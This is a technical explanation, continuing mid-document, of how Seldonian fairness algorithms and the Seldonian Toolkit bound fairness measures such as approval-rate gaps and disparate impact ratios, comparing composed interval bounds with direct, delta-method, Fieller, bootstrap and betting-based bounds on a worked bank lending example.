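The regression version of the experiment, which predicts the grade average itself, had a similar pattern. The limit on the difference between men's and women's average prediction errors was 0.05. The t version returned models with measured differences of 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.28 for ordinary linear regression, and it returned a model in all 43,303 runs. But each run left out just one student, so the runs used almost identical data and are weak evidence of how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data.

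### The replication

The Seldonian Toolkit's developers repeated the classification experiment with their own software. They used only the t formula, ran 50 trials per data size instead of 250, and replaced the original black-box search with gradient descent on a logistic regression model. The algorithm broke no constraints at any data size. It needed slightly less data than the 2019 version to reach its best accuracy and a solution rate of 1, which the developers attribute to the new search.

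A looser limit could also explain an improvement on demographic parity, even without a better search. The replication allowed a gap of 0.2, while the original allowed 0.15. A model with no sample gap needs about 44 percent fewer records under the looser limit.

### Trials on credit records

The caution that composition adds is easier to see with small data sets. Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on the German credit data, which cover 1,000 people. One experiment limited the gap in approval rates to 0.23 and used training sets of 90 to 400 people, with 50 trials. The algorithm used 40 percent of each training set for its search and 60 percent for the safety test, so even the largest safety set had only 240 people.

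With 240 people, split equally between men and women, Hoeffding's inequality and the margins printed in the paper give a composed half-width of 0.248 at δ = 0.05. An unequal split would make it larger. No model could therefore pass this test, even one with identical approval rates for men and women, although the limit is a generous 23 percentage points. The t formula gives a half-width of at most about 0.18 for equal groups, so a model with a sample gap of 0.05 could pass. Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the gap gives a half-width of 0.175, about the same as the composed t intervals.

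RobinHood did return models in this experiment, and with more data their expected reward approached that of the competing methods. In a second comparison on the loan data, with a disparate impact constraint and simulated rewards, the failure rate stayed within the allowed 5 percent. According to the paper, this is similar to its other results, which include an experiment on predicting whether people will commit another crime. The loan and crime experiments used 60 percent of all the data to check the returned models. For the loans, that is 600 people, which gives a measured gap a standard error of about 0.04. A model with a true gap of 0.20 could easily measure above 0.23, so some of the recorded failures may be due to sampling error in the check.

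Seldonian ML's tutorial uses the same 1,000 people with a stricter constraint, a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.9 in predictions of high credit risk. It ran 50 trials at each of 15 data sizes. No returned model violated the constraint, but some trials returned no model, even with all 1,000 records.

The algorithm found solutions, which is surprising because with 600 safety records in two equal groups, a model that labeled exactly 30 percent of each group as high risk would get a lower bound of only 0.67 on the ratio. It probably succeeded because the software averages the probabilities that a logistic model assigns to people instead of counting yes-or-no decisions. The tutorial's random classifier, for example, has a positive rate of 0.5 for every person. Probabilities vary less from person to person than decisions do, so the t formula gives them narrower intervals. But the constraint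 then limits the gap in average probabilities, and approval rates could differ by more if a bank used a cutoff to turn those probabilities into decisions.

### Why there were so few failures

A conservative bound would produce failure rates far below δ. Suppose a model has true approval rates of 0.45 and just under 0.30, so it barely breaks the demographic parity limit. The bank asked that such a model pass no more than once in 20 attempts. With the bank's 4,000 records, a direct test using the t formula and 0.025 for each direction would pass it about once in 40 attempts. The composed test would pass it about once in 1,000 attempts with the t formula and roughly once in 100,000 with Hoeffding's inequality.

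A low failure rate can have causes other than slack in the test. When data are scarce, these algorithms reject nearly every model, and a rejection doesn't count as a failure. The searches in these experiments also deliberately overestimate the width of the final interval and look for models that would pass anyway. Most of the models they propose are therefore comfortably inside the limit, so even a test with no slack would rarely be given a bad model to pass.

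The number of trials also limits what the results can establish. If the true failure rate were 5.8 percent, 50 trials would still have a 5 percent chance of containing no failures. Seeing no failures in 50 trials therefore doesn't quite confirm, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below a δ of 0.05. Seeing none in 250 trials would show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 1.2 percent. Pooling different data sizes gives more trials, but many of the added trials come from small data sets on which the algorithm returned nothing.

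None of these experiments isolates the effect of composing bounds. The 2019 comparison of Hoeffding's inequality with the t formula changes the interval for each base variable but keeps the same combination rules. The replication changes the search, the model and one of the limits together. Metevier and colleagues come closest to removing a single component. Their baseline, NaïveFairBandit, computes the same composed bounds but has no separate safety test and doesn't widen the intervals in its search, so a comparison with it measures the effect of holding data back. Their tutoring experiment can't isolate composition either, because each of its constraints has only one estimated quantity.

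To isolate the effect of composition, an experimenter would fix one model with known true rates, draw many safety sets, and apply the composed and direct bounds to each. The bank's 41 and 88 percent are the calculated results of such an experiment. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this experiment than the Seldonian trials do, because it estimates the fairness of a system already in use and doesn't search for a model. It reports significantly tighter estimates than those of an earlier monitor by Albarghouthi and colleagues on most of the arithmetic fairness formulas it considers.

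## Ways to get a tighter bound

The bank's current model approves women at 90 percent of the men's rate, but it fails the disparate impact test because the composed bound shows only that the ratio is at least 0.733, and the limit is 0.80. (The bound is 0.746 if the bank divides δ only between the two interval ends that affect it.) Other methods get a higher bound from the same 4,000 records, and some would let the model pass. Most of them work only under extra conditions, such as a formula of a particular shape or a sample large enough for a normal approximation.

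### Rewriting the formula

For the true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), the repeated TP made interval arithmetic return [0.5, 1.0] instead of the exact range, [0.6, 0.8]. Dividing the top and bottom by TP gives an equivalent formula that uses each variable once:

1 / (1 + FN/TP).

With TP in [0.3, 0.4] and FN in [0.1, 0.2], FN/TP lies in [0.25, 0.67]. Adding 1 gives [1.25, 1.67], and taking the reciprocal gives the exact range, [0.6, 0.8]. The guarantee stays the same because the two formulas agree whenever TP is above zero. But if the interval for TP extends below zero, FN/TP could take any value and the bound becomes infinite, so the software should first cut that interval off at zero.

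There is no general method, because some formulas cannot be rewritten to use each variable only once. In the reminder letter example, the share of borrowers who would repay is xy + (1 − x)z, where x is the share of small loans and y and z are the repayment rates for small and large loans. Suppose x lies in [0.7, 0.8], y in [0.85, 0.95] and z in [0.7, 0.9].

| Version | Variable that repeats | Computed range |
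|---|---|---|
| xy + (1 − x)z | x | 0.735 to 1.030 |
| z + x(y − z) | y and z do not both appear once: z repeats | 0.660 to 1.100 |
| y + (1 − x)(z − y) | y | 0.775 to 0.965 |
| Exact range | | 0.805 to 0.940 |

No rearrangement makes each variable appear only once. If one did, some operation would combine one variable with an expression containing the other two, and the relative effect of those two could not depend on the third. But the effect of y relative to z is x/(1 − x), which depends on x, and the relative effect of each other pair also depends on the remaining variable. The software can still compute a range from each of the three versions and keep their overlap. This uses no more of δ, because all three ranges are correct whenever the leaf intervals are.

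A slower method works for any formula. The software cuts each leaf's interval into slices, applies the rules to every combination of slices, and keeps the lowest and highest results. With ten slices each for TP and FN, the interval narrows from [0.5, 1.0] to [0.588, 0.816]. Ten slices per variable make 100 combinations for two variables and 10,000 for four, so formulas with many variables take much longer to compute.

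None of this helps with the bank's ratio, where the arithmetic is already exact.

### Narrower leaves

The bank can also keep composition and use better intervals for the two rates. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any observations between two limits, but approvals are yes-or-no data, so the bank can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the approval rate for which the probability of a count as low as the observed one equals the allowed failure probability. The interval is valid for every sample size. For 50 approvals among 1,000 women and δ = 0.05, its upper half-width is 0.013, compared with 0.039 from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.011 from the t formula.

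With Clopper-Pearson intervals, the composed lower bound on the bank's ratio rises from 0.746 to 0.790. The model still fails, but it would pass with about a quarter more records at the same sample rates. With Hoeffding's inequality, the bank would need nearly two and a half times as many records as it has now.

For observations that can take any value in a range, such as predicted probabilities, recent work builds intervals from betting games. *STaR-Bets* (2025) describes the basic argument. For each candidate value of the mean, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the observations in a game that would be fair if the candidate were correct. In a fair game, the gambler's wealth can't go below zero and doesn't grow on average, so it ends at 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. The interval contains the candidates for which the gambler's final wealth is below 1/δ. A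 good betting strategy stakes more when the observations vary little, so the interval can shrink with the spread, as the t interval does, without assuming a normal distribution. However, according to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), some betting intervals typically have no closed formula, and updating them takes more computation as the number of records grows.

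A designer can deliberately make each leaf's interval too short, so that only the combined bound has the requested confidence. Under a normal approximation, the bank's composed test adds 2.24 standard errors for each rate, but adding 1.43 for each would match a direct bound on the gap if the groups are independent. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) makes a related compromise when it compares two means by checking whether their betting intervals overlap. It chooses bets that balance short intervals against a high chance of overlap when the means are equal. The right amount of shortening depends on the formula, so a tool can't use the same amount for every formula.

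### Merging two leaves into one

If a formula contains a difference, the designer can make the whole difference one base variable. The Seldonian Toolkit's node for mean error differences does this by pairing men with women, as in the 2019 regression algorithm.

For the bank's demographic parity constraint, each pair would contribute 1 if the model approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers estimates the gap. Hoeffding's inequality with 1,000 pairs, a range of 2 and 0.025 for each direction gives a half-width of

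2 × √(ln(1/0.025) / 2000) = 0.086.

Here is how pairing compares with the alternatives:

| Bound on the gap | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Composed from two intervals, all records | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 pairs | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| Direct, all records | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Pairing is better than composition under the normal approximation but worse under Hoeffding's inequality, because pairing doubles the range. For numbers between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 1, the worst case, which occurs when half the pairs are at each extreme. The difference between two independent yes-or-no decisions has a variance of at most 0.5, and for the bank it is 0.47. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use this lower variance, which widens the paired interval by a factor of 1.41 compared with the direct one. Leaving out 2,000 men widens it by a further factor of 1.22.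 The normal approximation uses the measured variance, so its paired interval is wider only because of the missing men.

With groups of equal size, pairing would be about 8 percent tighter than composition even under Hoeffding's inequality. Doubling the range then widens the interval exactly as much as adding two half-widths does, but pairing doesn't have to divide δ between the rates. The advantage disappears once the larger group is about 1.4 times the size of the smaller.

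The bank can avoid discarding anyone by matching each woman with three men and averaging the men's decisions. Under the normal approximation, this reduces the half-width to 0.035, the same as the direct bound. Under Hoeffding's inequality, it stays at 0.086, because the average of three men's decisions minus one woman's can still range from −1 to 1. The bank must set any grouping without looking at the decisions, just as it must set the shares of δ before the test.

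Merging two quantities works best when both can be estimated from the same record. In the reinforcement learning algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, the constraint compares the expected penalty under the old policy with that under the new one. Each day's recorded penalty is an estimate for the old policy, and importance sampling reweights it to give an estimate for the new one. The designer can subtract the two estimates for each day and put one interval around the average difference. This uses all the data, and if the policies are similar, the two estimates tend to vary together, so much of their error cancels in the subtraction.

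### Bounding the ratio directly

Pairing can't produce a ratio, but the bank doesn't need the ratio itself. Write p₁ for the men's approval rate and p₂ for the women's. The ratio p₂/p₁ is at least 0.80 exactly when

0.80p₁ − p₂ ≤ 0.

Composition gives the same result for this version because it compares the same two interval ends. But the left side is now a weighted difference, which the bank can bound directly. Its sample value is 0.32 − 0.36 = −0.04. Hoeffding's inequality for sums with different ranges gives a half-width of 0.043 at δ = 0.05, so the upper bound is 0.003. The model narrowly fails, and about 14 percent more records would let it pass.

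Fieller's method turns this test into an interval. For every candidate ratio ρ, it asks whether p₂ − ρp₁ could plausibly be zero, and it keeps the candidates that satisfy

(p̂₂ − ρp̂₁)² ≤ z²(v₂ + ρ²v₁).

The hats mark sample rates, v₁ and v₂ are the estimated variances of those rates, and z is 1.645 for a failure probability of 0.05 on each side. Solving the quadratic gives a range from 0.831 to 0.972. Fieller's intervals are exact for normally distributed data if the t quantile replaces z, but they are approximate for approvals. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) derives them by simple geometric constructions and extends the idea to other classes of distributions.

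The delta method replaces the formula with a straight-line approximation around the estimates. If h is the formula and the estimates are independent, the variance of h is roughly the sum of each estimate's variance times the square of the slope of h in that direction. For the ratio, this gives a standard error of

(p̂₂/p̂₁) √(v₁/p̂₁² + v₂/p̂₂²) = 0.90 × 0.048 = 0.043,

and a lower bound of 0.90 − 1.645 × 0.043 = 0.829. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) uses the delta method for disparate impact and provides large-sample distributions for three fairness measures in all. It records four yes-or-no facts about each person, namely membership of each group and approval within each group, so its formula also covers data in which the group sizes are random.

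The bootstrap replaces the algebra with repeated sampling:

1. Draw 3,000 men at random from the bank's 3,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Draw 1,000 women in the same way.
2. Compute the ratio of the approval rates in this new sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the 5th percentile of the ratios as the lower bound.

For the bank, the result should be about 0.83. With large samples, the bootstrap and the delta method usually agree closely. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) used both to compute confidence intervals for disparate impact in the Adult data, a standard set of census records. The delta method gave 0.349 to 0.384, and the bootstrap, with 1,000 samples, gave 0.349 to 0.385. The survey recommends the delta method because it takes much less computing time.

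The next table gives the lower bound on the bank's ratio under each method. The composed bounds use a failure probability of 0.025 for each of the two interval endpoints that affect the result.

| Method | Lower bound | Verdict at 0.80 | Valid for every sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed, Hoeffding | 0.746 | fails | yes |
| Composed, Clopper-Pearson | 0.790 | fails | yes |
| Composed, normal approximation | 0.791 | fails | no |
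| Direct, Hoeffding | 0.794 | fails | yes |
| Delta method | 0.829 | passes | no |
| Fieller | 0.831 | passes | no |
| Bootstrap | about 0.83 | passes | no |

The normal approximation alone doesn't change the verdict, and neither does the direct bound alone. The model passes only with both.

### Where the approximations fail

The delta method, Fieller's method and the bootstrap all become reliable as samples grow, but none of them provides a way to determine how large a sample is needed. The simplest failure occurs when the count is zero. If a model approves none of 50 applicants who would default, the estimated variance is zero, and every bootstrap sample also contains no such approvals. The upper bound on the false positive rate is then exactly zero, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.058.

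Ratios are hard to bound when the denominator is near zero. Suppose the model approves 40 percent of men and 3 of the 50 applicants from a small minority, so that the ratio of the men's rate to the minority's is 6.7. The delta method gives a 95 percent interval from −0.7 to 14. Fieller's method gives a lower limit of 3.2 and no upper limit, though it also admits some large negative ratios, which are impossible for rates. Having no upper limit better reflects the uncertainty. If the minority's true rate were 2 percent, the ratio would be 20, and a sample of 50 would still contain three or more approvals about 8 percent of the time.

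*Ratios* (2007), a short guide to these intervals, cites proofs that a method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. This happens because the true denominator could be arbitrarily close to zero. The bank can avoid this problem by testing 0.80p₁ − p₂, which has a finite bound however rare approvals are, although the normal approximation could still be poor.

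The delta method also needs a formula with a well-defined slope, which an absolute value lacks at zero. If men and women have equal true approval rates, the true gap is zero, but nearly every bootstrap sample has a gap above zero. An interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the absolute gaps would then almost never contain the true gap. Only the lower end is wrong, so a constraint that limits the gap from above is safe. The upper end can be wrong for the lender who accepts either a low false positive rate or a low false negative rate, because the smaller of two rates has no well-defined slope where they are equal. If both rates are barely above the limit, the delta method can pass the model almost twice as often as δ allows.

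*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* bounds the absolute gap by first computing an interval for the signed gap and then applying the usual interval rule for absolute values. The interval for the signed gap can be computed directly instead of by combining two separate intervals. The same approach could work for equalized odds, with a direct bound on each of its two gaps and interval rules for the remaining steps.

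### Whole formulas without a normal approximation

*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger et al., 2023) extends the pairing idea to longer formulas and keeps a guarantee that holds for every sample size. The data are a stream of decisions from a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The variables in a formula are these probabilities, such as the chance of moving from "a woman applies" to "approved". Each visit to the first state gives a 1 if the process moves to the second and a 0 if it doesn't.

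For a sum or difference, the monitor adds or subtracts the results of matching visits. For a product, the two results must be independent so that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. When both probabilities belong to the same state, the monitor therefore takes the results from separate visits. This produces a single list of independent numbers whose mean is the value of the whole formula. The monitor then computes one Hoeffding interval for that mean, using all of δ.

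The paper plots the gain over the earlier monitor by Albarghouthi and colleagues, which combines separate intervals, but the text gives no numbers. If both methods use Hoeffding's inequality, the gain is easy to work out. For a sum of k probabilities, the combined interval is wider by a factor of

√(ln(2k/δ) / ln(2/δ)).

At δ = 0.05, this factor is 1.09 for two terms, 1.27 for ten and 1.50 for a hundred. The method avoids the widening caused by dividing δ, but not the larger widening caused by adding half-widths, because the range of the list grows with each term.

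Henzinger et al. also state that their approach is always at least as accurate as the earlier one. This is true for sums in which every variable has the same number of observations, but not for unequal groups. On the bank's data, their estimate of the difference is again the paired estimate, which has a half-width of 0.086, compared with 0.074 for composition. For products, either approach can give the tighter bound. With two rates of 0.5 measured on the same 1,000 people, using separate people for each factor gives a half-width of 0.061, while composition gives an upper bound 0.049 above the estimate. With two rates of 0.9, composition's margin grows to 0.086 and the single list is better.

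The method doesn't handle division, so the monitor rewrites the formula as A + B/C, where A, B and C contain no division. It gives each part δ/3 and combines the three intervals by interval arithmetic. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original. For equal opportunity, the paper assumes that the bank already knows what share of each group would repay, which avoids dividing by a variable. The approval rate among people who would repay is then the approval rate times the repayment rate among approved borrowers, divided by that known share.

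The later paper by Henzinger and colleagues shows that division can greatly increase the number of observations a monitor needs. In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, reducing the error margin to 0.1 took about 4 billion observations for a fairness measure without division, and about a trillion for the gap in approval rates, which required division. Both numbers are so large mainly because the monitor used a very pessimistic bound on how long the system's past continues to affect it.

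The 2023 paper also has a Bayesian monitor, which can handle a ratio of two probabilities as a whole. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what probabilities are plausible before any data, and computes the mean and variance of the formula given the data. Chebyshev's inequality then gives an interval that extends 4.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean at δ = 0.05. With a uniform prior, the lower bound on the bank's ratio would be about 0.71, even lower than the composed bound. The guarantee also means something different because it depends on the prior, and in the paper's experiments different priors gave very different intervals.

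### Joint confidence regions

Separate intervals for the men's and women's rates form a rectangle of possible pairs. The composed bound comes from the corner where the men's rate is as high as possible and the women's is as low as possible. A joint confidence region is a set of pairs that contains the true pair with the requested probability, and it can exclude the rectangle's corners.

Denoodt, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences*, build such regions from betting games, with one gambler for each rate. At δ = 0.05, the ordinary rectangle contains a pair of rates if neither gambler's wealth exceeds 40. The tighter region, which they call a portfolio, contains a pair if the average of the two wealths is at most 20. Near a corner of the rectangle, both wealths are close to 40, so the portfolio excludes that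 corner.

How much this helps depends on how wealth grows. If it grows roughly as the exponential of the squared distance from the estimate, the corner moves inward by about 10 percent for two rates and 25 percent for ten. As with the fairness monitor, this is about as much as dividing δ widens the intervals, and the half-widths still add up. The averaging has to be valid however the errors are related, so it can't take advantage of the errors for men and women being independent.

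The portfolio region has no explicit boundary, and checking a fine grid of points becomes impossible with many quantities. Denoodt and colleagues enclose the region in a box, a stretched ball, or the overlap of the two. These shapes remain valid because they contain the original region, and the computation needed for the box grows only linearly with the number of quantities. In their experiments, the new regions were consistently smaller than earlier ones that were practical to compute. A Seldonian algorithm could use the box directly in interval arithmetic, but with the other shapes it would have to search for the largest value of g inside them.

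If the groups are independent, the designer can multiply the evidence from each instead of averaging it. Turner and Grünwald (2022) do this for two yes-or-no rates in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*. Their method processes the data in blocks of fixed composition, such as three men and one woman for the bank. Before each block, it estimates the two rates from earlier blocks. It then divides the probability of the block's outcomes under these estimates by their probability under the closest pair of rates that breaks the constraint. It multiplies these ratios across blocks and rejects the hypothesis that the constraint is violated once the product exceeds 1/δ.

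This method suits both of the bank's constraints because the boundary of each unacceptable region is a straight line, p₂ = 0.80p₁ for the women-to-men ratio and p₂ = p₁ − 0.15 for the gap. Odds ratios have curved boundaries, and the region on one side of the curve is convex only in some cases, so Turner and Grünwald treat them separately.

The bank's model would probably still fail. Even if the method had used the final sample rates of 0.40 and 0.36 from the start, the product would be about 18, just short of the required 20, and learning the rates along the way usually lowers it. But the guarantee holds no matter when the bank stops testing, so it could add new applicants to the old records and continue testing the same model. An ordinary safety test would need entirely new data. A bank that tests only once could instead use an exact test, which checks binomial probabilities along the whole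 boundary, and the model would very likely pass.

### Any formula or a tight bound

Composition needs only a rule for each operation, so it can handle formulas its designer never thought of. The delta method and the bootstrap are almost as general. In dualbounds, a Python package for estimating treatment effects, the user writes a function of several averages and the software applies the delta method. The documentation's example combines a ratio and a product in one line of code. But the resulting interval is approximate, so an algorithm that used it would be quasi-Seldonian.

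The tighter bounds that hold for every sample size each cover a narrower class of constraints. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to weighted sums of averages, the fairness monitor also handles products, and the block method needs two groups and a suitable boundary. Someone has to derive each bound in advance or program the software to detect when it applies. That work seems worthwhile for the few fairness definitions that most users choose, because a direct bound on a gap needs less than half as much data as a composed one.

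A tool could use a direct bound for the formulas it recognizes and composition for everything else. It would have to choose between them based on the formula or the candidate data, before seeing the results on the safety data. If it instead computed both bounds and kept the lower one, each would need its own share of δ. Halving δ widens a Hoeffding half-width by only 11 percent at δ = 0.05, which is acceptable when the designer can't tell beforehand which bound will be tighter.

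## The Seldonian Toolkit, from typed formula to verdict

The Seldonian Toolkit uses composition for nearly every formula a user can type. It consists of two Python libraries and a graphical interface. One library, the Engine, trains and tests one model. The other, Experiments, repeats this on data sets of different sizes to show how much data a constraint needs. Hoag and colleagues presented the software in 2023. They wrote it for engineers who are usually not experts in machine learning or in the field their product is for, and who depend on doctors or hiring managers to define what is unsafe or unfair.

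The bank's current model approves 1,200 of the 3,000 men and 360 of the 1,000 women in the safety data. To limit the gap to 0.15, the bank gives the Engine a string and a δ:

```python
trees = make_parse_trees_from_constraints(
    constraint_strs=["abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) - 0.15"],
    deltas=[0.05],
    sub_regime="classification",
    columns=["M", "F"],
)
```

The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.make_parse_trees_from_constraints* builds one parse tree per constraint string and defaults to regression. The bank has to specify classification because regression has no positive rate.

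### From string to tree

The string has no inequality sign, so the Engine takes it as g without rearranging it. It then uses Python's own parser, which turns code into a syntax tree without running it. Python reads the string like this:

```
minus
├── abs
│   └── minus
│       ├── bar
│       │   ├── PR
│       │   └── [M]
│       └── bar
│           ├── PR
│           └── [F]
└── 0.15
```

In ordinary Python, the bar combines the bits of two numbers, and [M] is a list with one item. The Engine instead replaces each bar and its two branches with a single leaf, such as the positive rate among men. This reduces the diagram from ten nodes to six.

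The user must always put parentheses around `(PR | [M])` because Python subtracts before it applies the bar. Without them, Python would read `PR | [M] - PR | [F]` as `PR | ([M] - PR) | [F]`, which is meaningless here. Each node in the Engine's tree has at most two branches, so `min` and `max` take exactly two arguments. To compare three groups, a bank would have to write `min(a, min(b, c))`.

To recognize PR, the Engine checks the name against its list of measure functions for classification. It also checks that M and F are columns in the data. Each group needs its own column of zeros and ones, and the file that describes the data must list both columns as sensitive. Some names take a number in brackets. In reinforcement learning, `J_pi_new_[1]` is the new policy's expected value on an additional reward, such as a penalty for low blood sugar.

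### Four bounds and their shares of δ

Next, the Engine works down the tree to determine which bounds it needs. Because of the absolute value, this string needs both the lower and upper bounds on each approval rate, four in total.

By default, the Engine divides δ equally among the unique base variables, so each approval rate gets 0.025. Approval rates appear four times in the disparate impact formula, but only two are unique base variables, so each would again get 0.025.

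The user can instead supply a vector with one number per unique base variable. If the numbers don't add up to δ, the Engine rescales them so that they do. The vector [3, 1] would become 0.0375 and 0.0125. This prevents a user from accidentally using more than δ in total, but a bank that entered [0.01, 0.01] to get a stricter test would still get 0.025 for each rate. It would have to lower δ itself. The convenience function above has no argument for the vector, so the bank would have to build the tree with the Engine's `build_tree` method. The extra work is hardly worthwhile, because unequal shares would narrow the bank's bound by less than 1 percent.

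Each leaf stores one share of δ for its lower end and another for its upper end, but the Toolkit's documentation doesn't explain how the Engine divides a variable's share between them. For the bank's string, each end gets 0.0125 whether the Engine halves each variable's share or divides δ equally among the four bounds.

The rule matters when a formula needs only one end of an interval. Without the absolute value, the string needs only the upper end of the men's interval and the lower end of the women's. The upper bound on the gap is 0.087 if each of these ends gets the whole 0.025, and 0.094 if each gets half. The tree counts the unique bounds it needs, which suggests that the Engine doesn't assign any δ to unused ends. A user can check this by building the tree and reading `delta_lower` and `delta_upper` at each leaf.

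### From leaves to verdict

For the men's rate, the Engine selects the safety records in which M equals 1 and runs the model on them. The ẑ function for positive rates returns a list of 3,000 numbers, and the t formula turns the list into an interval. The Engine does the same for the 1,000 women and then applies the interval rules up the tree. With 0.0125 per end, and counting yes-or-no decisions, the results are:

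| Node | Ends needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Men's approval rate | both | 0.380 to 0.420 |
| Women's approval rate | both | 0.326 to 0.394 |
| Difference | both | −0.014 to 0.094 |
| Absolute difference | upper | 0.094 |
| Whole formula | upper | −0.056 |

The composed bound is below zero, so the model passes.

This calculation depends on the Engine using the right number of observations. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog*, an earlier version used the wrong number in some edge cases, and the Engine now always uses the length of the list from ẑ. The changelog doesn't describe those cases, but suppose a base variable pairs each woman with one man, so that 4,000 records yield 1,000 numbers. Dividing by √4,000 instead of √1,000 would make the interval half as wide as it should be, and the guarantee would fail without warning.

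The Engine must clear its stored intervals whenever the model or the data change. The Experiments library once did not do this before checking returned models on separate data, so its plot of how often models broke the constraint could have used old values. The developers have fixed this bug, which affected the evaluation of models but not the safety test.

The Engine's `run` method returns two values, `passed_safety` and `solution`. The toolkit's pages describe `solution` differently. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's overview, it contains the model's weights if the algorithm found a solution and "NSF", for "no solution found", if it didn't. According to the toolkit's *seldonian.seldonian algorithm.SeldonianAlgorithm*, it contains the weights that the search found, or "NSF", so `run` could return weights for a model that failed the safety test. A developer should therefore always check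 `passed_safety` before using the model.

A later version added a method for reading the composed bound after the test. The bank can then say with 95 percent confidence that this model's gap is at most 0.094, which is stronger than the verdict that the gap is within 0.15.

### How the bound guides the search

Before the safety test, the Engine has to find a model that is likely to pass. It can't use the safety data for this, so it predicts the composed bound from the candidate data. For each end of each leaf's interval, the predicted half-width is

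2 × (s / √n) × t(1 − δ′, n − 1).

Here s is the standard deviation in the candidate data, n is the number of observations the safety data will provide, and δ′ is that end's share of δ. The Engine passes the predicted intervals up the tree as usual.

The factor of 2 keeps the prediction from being too optimistic. The search favors models that do well on the candidate data, and some of that performance is luck. Even without this effect, a model that barely meets the limit on one data set will often fail to meet it on another. According to UMass' *Coding Environment Setup*, the more conservative prediction makes the algorithm less confident that a candidate is safe.

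For approval rates like the bank's, the two half-widths add up to 0.054. Without the extra factor, the search would accept a gap as large as 0.096 in the candidate data, since 0.096 plus 0.054 is 0.15. If the true gap were also 0.096, the model would fail the safety test about half the time. The factor doubles the predicted total to 0.108, so the search accepts a gap of at most 0.042. If the candidate data contain two thirds as many people as the safety data, a model at that limit would pass about 97 percent of the time. The actual chance is somewhat lower because the search tends to pick models whose gaps in the candidate data are small partly by luck.

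When data are scarce, widening can make the search reject models that would pass the safety test. With 750 men and 250 women in the safety data, the predicted half-widths would add up to about 0.217. The search would then predict failure for every model with similar approval rates, although a model with a sample gap below about 0.04 would pass. The user can change the factor for the whole formula or for each bound separately, which takes a vector of four numbers for the bank's string. The factor doesn't affect the guarantee, because the safety test doesn't use it.

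The Engine has two ways to search. The default in the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.candidate selection.candidate selection.CandidateSelection* is a black-box search that adds a large penalty whenever the predicted bound is above zero. The alternative is gradient descent, which uses slopes to decide how to change the model. It works with a formula of the form

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λU(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, f for its average error and U for the predicted composed bound. The number λ is never negative and sets how much the constraint counts. Each step changes θ to lower L and changes λ to raise it. When the predicted bound is above zero, λ grows and pushes the search toward fairer models. When the bound is below zero, λ shrinks and accuracy counts for more. If there are several constraints, each has its own λ.

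These opposing steps can make the search swing back and forth across the edge of the acceptable region. The developers added the Adam optimizer, which smooths each step using the previous ones, and found that it reduced the swings in every problem they had tried.

### Corners and flat regions

Gradient descent works best when a small change in the model causes a small change in the slope. Some operations in the constraint language don't behave this way.

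If the signed gap is d and the predicted half-widths add up to w, the upper bound on the absolute gap is |d| + w. Its slope is 1 when d is positive and −1 when d is negative, however small the gap is, so a search heading for zero can overshoot in one direction and then the other. This rarely matters for the bank, because the predicted bound is already acceptable at a gap of 0.042. With 750 men and 250 women, however, w alone exceeds 0.15, so even a gap of zero looks unacceptable. As a result, λ keeps growing, and the search can jump between models that favor men and models that favor women.

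For the lender who accepts either a low false positive rate or a low false negative rate, the constraint uses the minimum of the two, so its slope depends only on whichever rate currently has the smaller bound. The search will therefore move toward reducing that rate, even if reducing the other would lower accuracy less. Starting the search from several different models would make it less likely to end at the worse option.

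An infinite bound can't guide the search. In the earlier example, the model approves 10 of the 50 minority applicants. The t formula gives their approval rate a half-width of 0.132, so the interval stays above zero. The search doubles the half-width to 0.264, and the interval then includes zero. If the constraint's formula divides by this rate, the predicted bound is infinite for this model and all similar ones. The slope then doesn't show which way to adjust the model, and a black-box search can't rank two models by how close they are to passing. The bank could set the factor to 1 instead of 2 for this interval, start from a model that approves more minority applicants, or keep the bound finite by rewriting the constraint without division.

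Approval decisions also create flat regions. A tiny change in a model's weights usually changes nobody's decision, so the approval rate has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Predicted probabilities change with every small adjustment, which is a good reason to average them during the search.

Constraints also make training slower, since the Engine has to compute the predicted bounds as it trains. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial J*, the extra time depends on the number and complexity of the constraints. Graphics processors can reduce the training time for PyTorch and TensorFlow models, but training a large model under constraints still takes a lot of computation.

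### Adding a base variable

If the built-in measures don't cover what a user wants to limit, a developer can add a new base variable. The simplest way is to write a function that returns one number per record and register it under a name. For example, the function could return 1 for each record where changing race alone would change the model's decision, and 0 for the rest. If the developer called it FLIP, a user could then type `FLIP <= 0.01` to limit how often this happens.

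The default interval could be badly wrong here. If no decision changes among 1,000 applicants, the t formula gives an upper bound of exactly zero, as it would whatever the sample size, and the model passes however strict the limit is. FLIP also has a flat slope, like any yes-or-no decision, so the bank would have to use the black-box search or, during training, replace FLIP with the change in predicted probability.

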